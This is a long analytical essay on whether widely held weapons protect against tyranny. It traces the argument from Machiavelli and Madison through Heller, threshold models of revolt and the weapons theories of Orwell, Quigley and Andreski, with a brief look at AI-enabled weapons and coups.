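# Do widely held weapons protect against tyranny? The argument from militias to AI

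## What does the argument claim, and how is it meant to work?

The arms-balance argument is that spreading effective weapons widely among the people deters or defeats tyranny, meaning rule by force that the governed cannot remove or hold to account. Civic republicans, who thought a free state needs citizens able to defend it, applied the argument to militias, and James Madison adapted it to the new American federation. Libertarians later extended it to privately owned guns. Since the 2000s, several writers have applied it to nanotechnology, drones and artificial intelligence (AI).

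A president who expects to lose an election might think of cancelling it. He would first ask his ministers whether people would stay at home or protest, how many of them own rifles, whether they would fire on the police, and whether the army would shoot if he ordered it to. He would cancel the election if the answers reassured him, but hold it and accept defeat if they were bad enough. According to the argument, widely held weapons make the answers worse for him, so they can deter him without anybody firing a shot.

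Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The public holds effective weapons.
2. Enough people would use them, and use them together.
3. The ruler expects this.
4. The cost that the ruler expects outweighs what he would gain.
5. The armed public does not itself become the oppressor.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true. A population may own millions of rifles but never coordinate their use. It may be ready to revolt while the ruler, surrounded by flatterers, doesn't know it. A ruler who expects to be executed if he steps down may fully expect a revolt and fight anyway. And an armed public may deter a would-be dictator but then use its weapons to oppress a minority.

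The word "effective" refers to the dominant weapon, the weapon or system of weapons that decides most fights in a given period. Privately owned rifles matter more when infantry wins battles than when aircraft do. "The public" could mean either a militia or a large number of individuals who own guns. A militia consists of citizens organised and trained to fight part-time. It has officers, drill and a way of calling people out, so it starts with some of the coordination that scattered gun owners would have to improvise. Its traditional opposite is the standing army, a permanent, paid, professional force under the government's command.

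### Deterrence, bargaining and overthrow

The Heritage Foundation's *How Does an Armed People Secure a Free State?* quotes a sentence by Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century US Supreme Court justice, in defence of the argument. Story makes two claims in it. He says that the right to bear arms offers "a strong moral check against the usurpation and arbitrary power of rulers", and that if rulers succeed at first anyway, it will generally enable the people to resist and beat them. The first claim describes deterrence, which works before anyone has seized power, and the second describes overthrow, which works afterwards. Bargaining falls between the two. A ruler is already in place and nobody is able or willing to remove him, but he grants rights or votes because refusing would be dangerous.

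These routes have different requirements. Deterrence depends on what the ruler believes, so a bluff can work as well as a real force of partisans. Bargaining requires some assurance that the ruler will keep his side of the deal after the crowd has gone home, and overthrow requires winning. The historical record undercounts deterrence because it includes revolutions but usually omits coups that a general considered and abandoned. Even so, anyone who credits weapons with a peaceful century still has to rule out other causes.

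### The ruler's choice

Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), a study of how regimes come to allow open opposition, argues that a government is more likely to tolerate its opponents as the cost of toleration falls and as the cost of suppression rises. The further the cost of suppression exceeds the cost of toleration, the better the chances of a competitive regime. Adding the risk of losing power to this comparison turns it into a small model of the arms-balance argument.

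Let K be what conceding costs the ruler: the office, the income, perhaps his immunity from prosecution. Let R be the cost of repression itself, in money, dead policemen and lost trade. Let q be the chance that resistance overthrows him, and L what he loses if it does. The ruler represses when

K > R + qL

and concedes when the right-hand side is larger. Take K = 20, R = 5 and L = 100; the numbers are illustrative. If q is 0.1, repression costs 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15, which is less than 20, and he represses. If q is 0.2, repression costs 25 and he concedes. The turning point lies at q = (K − R)/L, which here is 0.15.

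The ruler may give way even if the people would probably lose. With these numbers, he gives way to an uprising that has a one in six chance of success, because he would lose so much if it succeeded. Weapons that raise q from 0.02 to 0.12 make an uprising six times as likely to succeed, and they will probably make the repression bloodier, but they do not change his decision to repress.

Weapons can also raise R, because an armed public can inflict losses on those who rule it even with little hope of winning. If several policemen die searching each village, R might rise from 5 to 12, and then q only has to exceed 0.08.

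K can also change, and it often rises. For a ruler who expects a trial and a long sentence after stepping down, K may be nearer 60, and q has to pass 0.55 before he yields. Conceding may also invite further demands. Takagi (2019) describes a model in which poor people cannot see how strong the regime is and may take a reform as a sign of weakness, which encourages them to ask for something more radical. A ruler who foresees this will count the later demands as part of what he would lose by making the first concession.

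The ruler decides using his own estimate of q, which can be wrong. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 but he believes it is 0.05. He estimates the loss from repression at 10, sends out the troops, and faces a revolt whose true odds should have deterred him. If the true chance is 0.05 but he believes it is 0.2, his overestimate deters him and saves the election.

### What q depends on

Weapons affect q, as do numbers, coordination, outside help and soldiers' willingness to obey, and these factors interact. One can split q into the chance that enough people rise and the chance that a rising of that size succeeds. If the first is 0.4 and the second is 0.25, q is 0.1. Weapons that double the chance of winning raise q to 0.2, and the ruler in the example concedes. But if the prospect of gunfire keeps cautious people at home and halves the chance of a large rising, q falls back to 0.1 and the weapons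 bring no net gain. Civil resistance, meaning organised unarmed opposition such as strikes, boycotts and mass protest, relies heavily on turnout, so it matters a great deal whether guns raise or lower turnout, which this calculation cannot show.

Coordination is the part most often missing from the popular version of the argument. Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group he would have to see join first. Instigators have a threshold of zero, while respectable citizens, who have more to lose from an arrest, may have one of 80 or 90 per cent. He illustrated this with a crowd of a hundred people whose thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The instigator starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins him, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until everybody riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 is removed, the instigator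 riots alone, even though the crowd is almost the same.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, applied thresholds to revolution and added that people hide what they think. In his model, a person's public preference between the government and the opposition may differ from his private one. The side he takes publicly depends on the reward or punishment for being known to support it, and on the discomfort of professing something he does not believe. The reward grows as the side grows. Kuran leaves out any hope of changing the outcome, because one person's influence on it is negligible. Someone who hates the regime will therefore support it publicly as long as nearly everyone else does, and will change sides once he expects the opposition to be large enough. Those who hate the regime most switch first, which makes switching safer for people who oppose it less strongly.

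Three of Kuran's examples describe countries that would look the same to their rulers. In the first, the government has unanimous public support, which holds as long as people expect the opposition to stay below 20 per cent. If something convinces them that the true share is higher, people start joining the opposition and continue until everyone has joined. In the second, the tipping point is 50 per cent and the opposition ends with 80 per cent. In the third, no change in expectations, however large, can start a revolution.

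Kuran's historical cases suggest that people close to events also find it hard to tell them apart. Weeks before the tsar fell in 1917, Lenin, speaking in Switzerland, predicted that his own generation would die before the revolution came to Russia. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, even Khomeini privately expected the Shah to survive. This is a problem for deterrence in particular, because hidden discontent can't deter a ruler, even if it may later bring him down. A country can be one shock away from revolt while the ruler, who sees only public support, puts q close to zero.

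Guns could affect this process in several ways. A rifle at home might lower its owner's threshold, or raise it by making it more dangerous to be caught. A small armed group might also change what everyone else believes. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, modelled a vanguard that uses violence to convince the public that hostility to the government is widespread. His model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may occur and another in which it certainly does not, so the result depends on what people expect of one another as well as on the means of violence.

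Outside help works partly in the same way. In Kuran's model, money from abroad lets the opposition reward its supporters better, which can help lower the tipping point from 50 per cent to 20. The model also gives some people more weight than others, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district, and a small but influential share of the population can carry out a revolution by itself. That is why the obedience of soldiers matters so much. In the years before February 1917, the tsar's army seemed loyal, and observers thought a revolution was impossible without its cooperation. Soldiers have thresholds too, and these matter at least as long as the ruler needs human soldiers.

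### Votes as the price of avoiding revolution

The best-known formal account of the bargaining route does not include weapons. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the threat of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to people who would then tax them. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 followed the Luddite riots, the Peterloo massacre of 1819 and the Swing riots of 1830. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought the reform to Parliament, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

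Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite extended the vote instead of simply handing out money because a promise to keep paying would not have been credible. The poor can threaten revolution only in some periods, perhaps during a slump or a lost war. When the danger passes, the elite has no reason to go on paying, and the poor know this. In the model, the elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it, so granting the vote commits it to future redistribution.

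The outcome then depends on how often the threat recurs. Acemoglu and Robinson call this frequency q, but it is written p here to distinguish it from the chance of overthrow. Suppose, using illustrative numbers consistent with their equations, that a revolution is worth 12.5 to a poor person, after allowing for what it destroys, and that democracy is worth 15. Transfers made only while revolution threatens are worth 10.5 + 4.5p. If p is 0.2, the transfers are worth 11.4, so the poor do better by revolting and the elite cannot prevent it with transfers alone. If p is 0.6, the transfers are worth 13.2, and the elite can use them to prevent a revolution without giving up power.

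So rulers extend the vote when the threat is rare and give handouts when it is frequent. Acemoglu and Robinson offer this as a reason why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the period, got a welfare state without a wider franchise, while Britain and France extended theirs. This has an odd implication for the arms-balance argument. Weapons that people keep permanently at home resemble a permanent threat, so if the model is right, they might secure steady concessions but make a lasting change in who rules less likely.

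The model also assumes much of what the arms-balance argument has to prove. Any revolution that the poor attempt succeeds, and the elite can redistribute or extend the vote but cannot use repression. People who stay at home can be shut out of the spoils, which removes the incentive to let others take the risks, and the paper sets aside the remaining coordination problem in a footnote. Freedom from tyranny is harder to restrict to participants than confiscated land, because people who stay at home benefit from it too. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) have since circulated a correction to the paper.

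There is fairly good evidence that the threat of revolution itself prompts reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts how the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany were followed by reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, measuring the threat in each country by revolutionary events in its neighbours, and found strong support for it. It also found some evidence that war brought wider suffrage.

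A closer look at Britain gives more mixed results. Aidt and Franck found that political violence affected the general election of 1831, which was essential to the reform's success. When members of Parliament voted on the bill, however, demonstrations, meetings and petitions swayed them, while violence did not. All of this work measures unrest rather than weapon ownership. It supports the idea that frightened rulers make concessions, but it doesn't show how much private weapons add to their fear.

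### Newer weapons in the same model

Newer technologies affect the same quantities. An AI-enabled weapon uses AI to find, choose or reach its target, or to coordinate with others. Such weapons might raise q if many private individuals held them, and might lower R if the ruler did. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters, which would remove the chance that those supporters refuse.

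Some people propose to spread AI itself by releasing open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then run or modify the model. Running it takes compute, meaning the hardware and running time available for training and operating AI. A ruler with a thousand times the compute of his subjects can run many more copies of the same model, so an equal right to download it does not give them equal power.

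A technology is offence-dominant when attacking with it takes far fewer resources than defending against it. Molecular manufacturing, also known as advanced nanotechnology, is a hypothetical technology for building products atom by atom, possibly including weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed d/acc, a programme for speeding up defensive and decentralised technologies in preference to offensive ones.

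### The same sum for a faction

The inequality applies whether or not the armed group's cause is just, so the rifles that kept one president from cancelling an election can also keep his successor from holding one in a hostile county. An elected government can take the place of the ruler, and an armed faction can take the place of the people, such as a group that refuses a lawful tax or wants to keep its neighbours from voting. K is then what the government and everyone it protects lose by giving way. With the earlier numbers, the government enforces the law when q is 0.1 and backs down when q is 0.2.

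Factions may even gain more from weapons than majorities do. A movement with most of the country behind it can strike, vote and hold mass protests, while a small one has few of these options and depends more on force. A weapon that lets ten people do what would otherwise take a thousand is most useful to a group that could never recruit a thousand. The problem is worse when the technology favours attack over defence.

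An essay from the Cato Institute defends the argument against this by distinguishing the American Revolution from the Whiskey Rebellion and Fries's Rebellion, two anti-tax risings in Pennsylvania in the 1790s. According to the essay, the Pennsylvania mobs went too far by using armed force, and the federal government called out state militias to put them down, whereas the delegates who declared independence represented the state governments. The essay ties this to the principle of intermediate magistrates, which holds that lower officials who answer to a community have to lead the resistance.

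Critics argue that the theory permits far more than resistance led by officials. Henigan's *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment* (1991) maintains that reading the US Constitution's right to arms as a check on government amounts to giving all citizens a constitutional right of armed insurrection. Most defenders would not accept a claim that strong, but requiring officials to lead does not remove the practical worry behind it. People who take up arms against a government generally believe, or at least say, that it is a tyranny, and they may not wait for a state legislature to agree. How far officials can hold them back depends on who commands the armed public, and officials can restrain a militia under state officers much more easily than a country of individual gun owners.

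## Who made the argument, and what kind of armed public did they have in mind?

The first writers to make the argument assumed that somebody would command the armed public, and most of them wanted service to be compulsory. Niccolò Machiavelli, who organised a militia for the Florentine republic in 1506, started from the problem of hired soldiers. In *The Prince* he calls mercenaries useless and dangerous, because a bad captain loses the war and a good one may turn on his employer. He says that Rome, Sparta and the Swiss armed their own people and stayed free.

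Machiavelli also thought that an armed public could strengthen a ruler. The same book advises a new prince to arm his subjects, since men who get their weapons from him become his partisans. Spanish professionals routed Machiavelli's own militia at Prato in 1512, and the republic fell within weeks.

James Harrington gave the theory an economic basis in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). He argued that armies must be fed, so whoever owns the land can support one. If one man owns three-quarters of it, the country will be an absolute monarchy, while a commonwealth needs land spread widely among the people. As Levinson (1989) explains in *The Embarrassing Second Amendment*, an essay that revived this tradition among American lawyers, Harrington thought property made men independent of employers and landlords, and he wanted these independent farmers to bear arms in a militia. He excluded servants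 from it. Arming a man whose landlord can evict him may only add to the landlord's strength.

The question became urgent in England in 1697, when peace with France left William III with a large army that he wanted to keep. John Trenchard and Walter Moyle argued in a pamphlet that a standing army was inconsistent with a free government. The next year Andrew Fletcher, a Scottish politician, proposed militia camps where every young man would train for a year or two. Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men in 1699, but it grew again. Britain kept professional soldiers throughout the eighteenth century without the despotism at home that Trenchard had predicted. One common explanation is that Parliament controlled the soldiers' pay. That is a problem for the militia's advocates, because it suggests that an elected assembly can restrain an army without a rival armed force.

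### Madison's arithmetic

James Madison put numbers on the argument in January 1788, while trying to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Its opponents feared that the new federal government would raise an army and crush the states. In *Federalist, no. 46*, Madison thought this far-fetched, since voters would have to keep electing traitors and paying for the army. But he also considered what would happen if the government did raise such an army. He reckoned that no country could keep a standing army of more than one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, who would face a militia of nearly half a million.

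The militia would therefore outnumber the army by between 17 and 20 to one. Madison's fractions imply 625,000 to 750,000 people able to bear arms, so he was counting on at least two-thirds of them. If only a tenth of his half million turned out, each regular would face at most two militiamen, some of whom might not have had muskets. Henigan's *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment* quotes Patrick Henry telling Virginia's ratifying convention that the state's legislature had tried for many years to fully arm its militia and was still far from doing so.

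Madison relied on organization as well as numbers. His militiamen have officers chosen from among themselves, and state governments that they trust unite and lead them. He compares them with the subjects of European kings, who were afraid to let their people have weapons. He says those subjects might be able to free themselves with arms alone, but he is certain that every tyranny in Europe would fall if they also had local governments to "collect the national will, and direct the national force". Defenders of private gun ownership can cite his remark about arms alone, but he was confident of success only if the people also had local governments to organize them.

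Local governments can solve the coordination problem that Granovetter and Kuran described. When a legislature votes to resist and calls out the militia, everybody in the state learns at the same time that the uprising will be large.

Levinson mentions an episode that came close to testing this. In 1801 the House of Representatives had to break a tie for the presidency between Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr, and several governors threatened to call out their militias if the Federalists in Congress refused to elect Jefferson. Enough Federalists gave way. They had other reasons, including Alexander Hamilton's advice that Burr would be worse, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed. The threat came from elected governors with officers under them, as Madison's account requires.

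The states no longer have the mass militia Madison relied on, and the president can call the National Guard, its modern form, into federal service. The federal army is still well below Madison's ceiling by the figures in Constituting America's *Federalist No. 46*, a commentary on the essay, which puts active-duty US forces at about 1.5 million in 2008–09, roughly half of one per cent of the population. The commentary also counts 14.8 million state and local employees against 4.3 million federal employees and troops, and suggests that the states keep the advantage so far as a job creates loyalty, though many of the state and local employees are teachers and clerks.

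### Hamilton's doubts and Story's worry

Hamilton doubted that Madison's half million could ever become soldiers. In *The Federalist 29*, published three weeks before Madison's essay under their shared pen name, Publius, he called training the whole militia futile and injurious. Military skill takes practice, and drilling every farmer would cost almost as much in lost labour each year as all the states spent on civil government. Hamilton would settle for seeing that the people at large had weapons, and for assembling them once or twice a year to check. He wanted serious training only for a "select corps" of moderate size. If the government ever raised a large army, he argued, these citizens would be nearly as good as the regulars and could defend everyone's rights.

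Hamilton's opponents feared that a ruler could fill a small trained force with his own supporters. Charles II and James II of England had used select militias loyal to them to suppress dissidents, partly by taking their weapons. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) recounts this history in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which struck down Washington's handgun ban. Hamilton replied that the states would appoint the officers, and asked where fear would end if Americans could not trust "our sons, our brothers, our neighbours". But the men who searched houses for the Stuart kings presumably also had family among the public, and they still carried out the searches.

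The Second Amendment, ratified in 1791, calls a well regulated militia necessary to the security of a free state and protects the right of the people to keep and bear arms. Forty years later, Story's *Commentaries on the Constitution* praised the right as a check on rulers, in the sentence that modern defenders quote. Story then complained that Americans were growing indifferent to militia discipline and wanted to be rid of its burdens. He wrote that it was difficult to see how the people could stay "duly armed" without some organisation. Drill is tedious, and the tyranny it guards against may never come, so each man has a reason to leave the drilling to his neighbours.

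### From a duty to a right

Thomas Cooley, a later constitutional commentator, saw another weakness in relying on the militia, which is that the government decides whom to enrol. If only enrolled men had a right to arms, the government could defeat the guarantee by enrolling very few men or none. Cooley concluded that the right must belong to the people from whom a militia could come, whether or not the government had called them up. Both Levinson and the majority in *Heller* use his reasoning, which starts from the old militia but supports a private right that doesn't depend on one.

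Levinson was an unlikely champion of this view. He belonged to the American Civil Liberties Union, which read the amendment as protecting only state militias, and he wrote for liberal lawyers whom he expected to disagree with him. He proposed that eighteenth-century thought allowed for the armed citizenry as a third check, alongside the national government and the states, "however futile that might appear as a practical matter". *The Second Amendment*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, treats his essay as the breakthrough for the individual-right reading. Halbrook (2007), a lawyer who has argued gun cases before the Supreme Court, ranks arms as the "ultimate check", after elections, juries, speech, the press and petitions. The Cato Institute's *Second Amendment — No Longer Embarrassing* (2008) welcomed *Heller* within days of the ruling. Some writers have since applied the private-right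 version to AI.

The armed public in this version consists of private gun owners rather than militiamen. According to Henigan, colonial militiamen usually had to train for four to eight days a year, bring their own muskets, powder and shot, and pay fines if they failed to appear. A private owner has none of these obligations. He may shoot well without ever having taken an order, or own a pistol and never fire it.

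The change from duty to right also affects who is armed. If nearly every man in a district has to serve, the militia will include men with most of the district's political opinions, so one party would find it hard to turn the militia on the other. When owning weapons is optional, they go to people who want them and can afford them, and these people may lean heavily to one side. One half of the public could then be much better armed than the other, even in a country with a great many guns.

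Private ownership has advantages, however. A government cannot abolish it by neglecting to hold musters or by dismissing a few hundred officers. It also gives people some defence if their own state government oppresses them, when a militia under the governor's command would be little help. Levinson points out that Madison himself thought small republics were likely to fall under the control of a dominant local faction.

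### Who counted as the people

The Militia Act of 1792 enrolled free, able-bodied white male citizens aged 18 to 44. States then amended their own militia laws to exclude free Black men, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Heller*. According to Annenberg Classroom, most gun laws in the decades after the Second Amendment regulated or prohibited possession by native tribes, slaves and free Black people. The 1689 English right to arms had covered only Protestants, and allowed them only arms suited to their social rank.

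The first US census, in 1790, counted about 3.9 million people, nearly 700,000 of them slaves. The militia helped keep them enslaved. A Georgia law of 1770 required men who qualified for militia duty to carry firearms to church to protect against "internal dangers and insurrections", in a colony where nearly half the population was enslaved. The armed public there was already the oppressor, so the argument's fifth premise was false from the start.

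In *Dred Scott* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney reasoned that citizenship would give Black Americans the right to keep and carry arms. He thought it inconceivable that the founders had intended this, so he concluded that Black people could not be citizens. Levinson notes the irony that opponents of gun control now rely on the passage because it treats the right to arms as an individual right.

A defender can answer that the exclusions were unjust and the remedy is to arm the excluded too. The majority in *Heller* added that a right tied to the militia would protect only those whom Congress chose to admit. But an individual right can also fail the people who most need it. In *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of white mob members for depriving Black people of their right to arms. It held that the Second Amendment restrained only the federal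 government. Louisiana's governor had disbanded the local militia unit the year before the mob attacked.

### Who decides when to fight?

In Madison's version, state governments decide whether to resist. If the right to resist belongs to private individuals, it is unclear who decides. Henigan argues that if the courts decide whether a government has become a tyranny, one branch of that government controls the right to resist it, and the right is worth little. If each citizen decides for himself, the state apparently cannot prosecute someone for shooting an official he sincerely believed was a tyrant. Henigan adds that the Constitution lets Congress call out the militia to suppress insurrections, and concludes that the militia cannot also be an instrument for starting them.

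That last point is less decisive than it looks. Madison expected the same men to put down a riot when Congress lawfully called on them and to follow their states against a Congress that had seized power. More importantly, armed citizens can deter a ruler without having a legal right to revolt. Knowing that the courts would convict the gunman does little to reduce a ruler's fear of being shot. A state can protect ownership of a rifle and still punish anybody who fires it at a policeman. Henigan himself accepts that there may be a natural right to resist tyranny, as the Declaration of Independence claims, but he objects to making it a constitutional right.

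Henigan's argument about private armies is harder to answer. Resistance usually needs organisation before the crisis comes, and the law can't easily allow only people with good causes to organise. The Ku Klux Klan in Texas trained a paramilitary group, the Texas Emergency Reserve, to intimidate Vietnamese fishermen who competed with white ones. The Klan claimed Second Amendment protection, but a court rejected the claim and upheld the state's ban on private armies. Henigan asks what would follow if the Klan had trained to threaten officials desegregating schools, a policy it sincerely regarded as tyranny.

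American law has let states ban private military companies. The Supreme Court upheld such a ban in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), and the *Heller* majority remarked that no supporter of the individual right disputes the states' power to impose one. *Heller* also says that able-bodied men can better resist tyranny when they are trained and organised. Americans thus have a constitutional right to weapons but no right to drill with them in a private company, even though both Madison and Story thought organisation essential.

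### Rifles against bombers and tanks

In an article published by the Lifeboat Foundation, the futurist Franco Cortese argues that technology has overtaken the Second Amendment. In 1791 soldiers and citizens both used muskets, he writes, so an army's advantage came from numbers, whereas now it comes from better weapons. He exaggerates the old equality, since eighteenth-century armies also had artillery and far better drill, but he is roughly right about infantry weapons. George Orwell considered the price of weapons as well as their power.

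The *Heller* majority concedes much of this, allowing that "no amount of small arms could be useful against modern-day bombers and tanks" and that an effective modern militia might need weapons that are highly unusual among civilians. But it holds that these developments cannot change what the amendment means. On its reading, the amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes, which leaves room to ban the M-16 rifle. This rule is rather circular, because a weapon that civilians are barred from owning from the start will never come into common use. It also separates the right to bear arms from the purpose of resisting an army. Henigan points out that without some such limit, the anti-tyranny theory would protect a machine gun or a bazooka more than a hunting rifle.

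Harry Bentham (2014), a British writer, argued in *RE: Does Advanced Technology Make the 2nd Amendment Redundant?*, a reply to Cortese, that the comparison with bombers overlooks how governments fight at home. A state has to live with the damage and pay for the repairs, and it loses support with every bystander it kills. He therefore expects a domestic war to be decided mostly by rifles, helped by sabotage, foreign aid and soldiers who change sides. His examples of lightly armed rebels who pushed modern states into civil war include Yugoslavia, Somalia, Libya and Syria.

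These examples show that light weapons can wreck a state, which is different from securing a free one. Syria also counts against his claim that governments hold back, because its air force had been bombing Syrian cities for about two years when he wrote. In a comment under the article, the novelist David Brin objected that a mass uprising in America would probably face as many armed "tories" as rebels. He thought everything would depend on the troops' attitudes.

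Levinson offers a more modest reply that doesn't depend on armed citizens beating the army. He argues that a government can suppress a wholly disarmed population more easily, "for good or for ill", than a population that could kill its soldiers and officials. He wrote in the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and he quotes a gun-rights supporter who believed that China's rulers would hardly have dared to fire on an armed people. He also cites Northern Ireland and the territories occupied by Israel, where the army's sophisticated weapons had not ended resistance.

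In the earlier model, this reply concerns R, the cost of repression. If q, the chance of overthrow, is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, guns that raise R from 5 to 12 make a ruler give way when conceding costs him 20, but not when it costs him 60. China's leaders thought the Communist Party's survival was at stake in 1989, so their cost of conceding was nearer to 60. Guns in the crowd might also have lowered q, because soldiers under fire might have hesitated less than they did that May, when unarmed residents blocked the army's first advance into Beijing.

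Levinson's other examples are mixed. Armed groups in Northern Ireland inflicted heavy losses on Britain for decades and eventually took part in a political settlement, but they did not drive it out. The Palestinian uprising under way in 1989 relied largely on strikes, boycotts and stones, so it is weak evidence about guns.

Whatever protection private guns provide, they also lead to deaths in ordinary years. Levinson cites a speech by Lewis Powell, a retired Supreme Court justice, who noted that Americans committed over 40,000 murders in 1986 and 1987, 60 per cent of them with firearms. That is about 12,000 gun murders a year. England and Wales had 662 homicides in 1986, and fewer than 8 per cent involved firearms. If a quarter of the American gun murders would not have happened without widespread private ownership (a figure chosen only for illustration), that is 3,000 lives a year, or 300,000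 over a century. Levinson answers that every right does some social harm, and that people who defend free speech or the rights of the accused do not abandon those rights when harm results. That may persuade a judge deciding whether to honour a right, but a country choosing its gun laws can't learn from it how much protection it gets for those lives.

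## Do cheap weapons favour democracy?

Comparing periods of history may give a rough idea of how much protection weapons offer. If the argument is right, ordinary people should have been freer when they could afford the best weapons of their day. George Orwell thought this was true on the whole in his essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945).

Writing ten weeks after Hiroshima, he complained that the newspapers had printed diagrams of protons and neutrons but hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought this was the urgent question because of a rule he drew from history. Despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, but when it is cheap and simple "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He expected exceptions and claimed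 only that the rule was generally true.

Cost affects who can buy a weapon, but a ruler can more easily cut off the supply if the weapon is hard to make. Orwell says that people could make the flintlock musket almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle that followed was more complex, but scores of countries could make it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and economical with ammunition.

He adds that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A rifle costs the same after machine guns appear, but it gives its owner less of a chance. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing what weapons the ruler can buy, as well as what his subjects can. The condition also makes the rule harder to test, because a defender of the rule can explain any failed revolt by saying that the government must have had an answer.

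Orwell credits the musket with the success of the American and French revolutions. He lists Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and Tibetans as peoples who fought for independence with the rifle, sometimes successfully. But independence from a foreign power is different from democracy. Abyssinia beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 but remained under an emperor, and the Boer republics denied their Black majority the vote.

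Orwell thought that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He did not say which was more likely. A weapon that lets any owner destroy a city also raises problems that rifles do not. Because the bomb was in fact as hard to produce as a battleship, he expected two or three unconquerable super-states, each ruled by an oligarchy, and an even more hopeless future for subject peoples. This forecast was largely wrong. Three of the first five nuclear powers were democracies and remained so, and most of the European colonial empires were gone within thirty years.

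### Amateur and specialist weapons

The American historian Carroll Quigley (1983), in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, defined the theory's terms more precisely. He counts a weapon as cheap if an ordinary man could save its price within a year, and as easy to use if such a man could master it in weeks or months. "Amateur" weapons are both cheap and easy to use, while "specialist" weapons are expensive and difficult. The English longbow falls between the two, because the bow was cheap but an archer needed years of practice.

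Quigley puts the golden age of amateur weapons at about 1880, when an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for little more than a hundred dollars. He claims that no government could get anything better, which is wrong, since armies already had Gatling guns and steel artillery. But he is right that the ordinary infantryman's weapon was affordable to a civilian, which had not been true of a knight's horse and armour.

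Quigley's table of weapons and politics covers the West from the Stone Age onwards. From the fourth century BC, specialist weapons prevail until about 1780 and authoritarian rule until about 1830. Amateur weapons then dominate until 1917 and democracy until 1934. After that, the table lists specialist weapons and authoritarian rule again, with no end date. Quigley was right about the weapons, as jets and missiles became ever more expensive, but many more countries held competitive elections in 2000 than in 1934. Politics could be slow to catch up, and Quigley does allow for delays, but he thought they had become shorter over the centuries, so a delay of more than eighty years counts against him.

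According to *Suffrage (voting right) and the widespread availability of cheap and easy-to-use firearms* (Sachdeva, 2023), Quigley died before his manuscript got past about the year 1500. He therefore only sketched the age of the rifle, which fits his theory best, in the introduction.

In a 1961 passage that opens a chapter republished by the Independent Institute (1983), Quigley hoped for weapons so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas could defeat the great powers' arsenals and revive democracy. In the following decades, guerrillas with cheap rifles did win wars in Vietnam, Mozambique and elsewhere, but they then set up one-party states.

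### How many fighters does a ruler need?

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski focused on how many people fight, rather than the price of their weapons. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954) he introduced the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a state uses in war. He expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal, because rulers who depend on many people have to treat them better. *Stanislav Andreski* (Liberty and Power, 2005), an online summary of the book, quotes his view that military organisation shapes society mainly by distributing "naked power", the ability to use violence.

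Suppose a country has a million men fit to fight, and 300,000 of them support the king. If his wars require 10,000 horsemen, he has thirty times as many supporters as he needs. If they require 600,000 infantrymen, at least half must come from men who don't support him, and he has to bribe, frighten or persuade them. The price of a musket doesn't matter here, since the king may pay for all of them. If he could fight with robots, he wouldn't need to recruit men who don't support him.

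The two theories can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same army. Poor conscripts who operate expensive, state-owned guns have no power according to Quigley, but may have a good deal according to Andreski.

Andreski thought that numbers mattered, but he treated the ease of suppressing a population as a separate cause. He expected the growing advantage of organised armed forces over unarmed people to make it fairly easy to hold down the population of the whole world. He doubted that the United States would remain liberal if it achieved world hegemony.

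### Greek infantry and Athenian rowers

Greek hoplites, infantrymen with a spear and a large shield, are the best ancient case for the price theory. Quigley argues that iron became cheaper and Greeks richer, so by about 600 BC a substantial share of men in most Greek areas could afford the equipment. Citizen-soldiers then dominated their cities, some of which became democracies. But hoplites also fought for oligarchies such as Corinth, and Sparta used them to force a much larger population of serfs, the helots, to work the fields. Even in Athens the armed public was a minority. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that only 10 to 20 per cent of the city's residents were citizens.

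Athens's other main weapon was the trireme, a warship with about 170 rowers. The hull alone cost roughly 6,000 drachmas, more than sixteen years' pay for a skilled workman earning about one drachma a day. Its price makes it a specialist weapon, yet the poorest citizens gained most from it. A fleet of 200 ships needed 34,000 rowers, more than Athens's wealthier families could supply. An unknown Athenian pamphleteer of the fifth century BC, whom scholars call Pseudo-Xenophon, wrote that the poor deserve their power because they row the ships. His account is more convincing because he disliked democracy.

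But the need for rowers cannot explain how the democracy began, because Cleisthenes carried out his democratic reforms in 508 BC, about 25 years before Athens built its great fleet. And the Phoenicians who rowed similar ships for the king of Persia did not get a vote.

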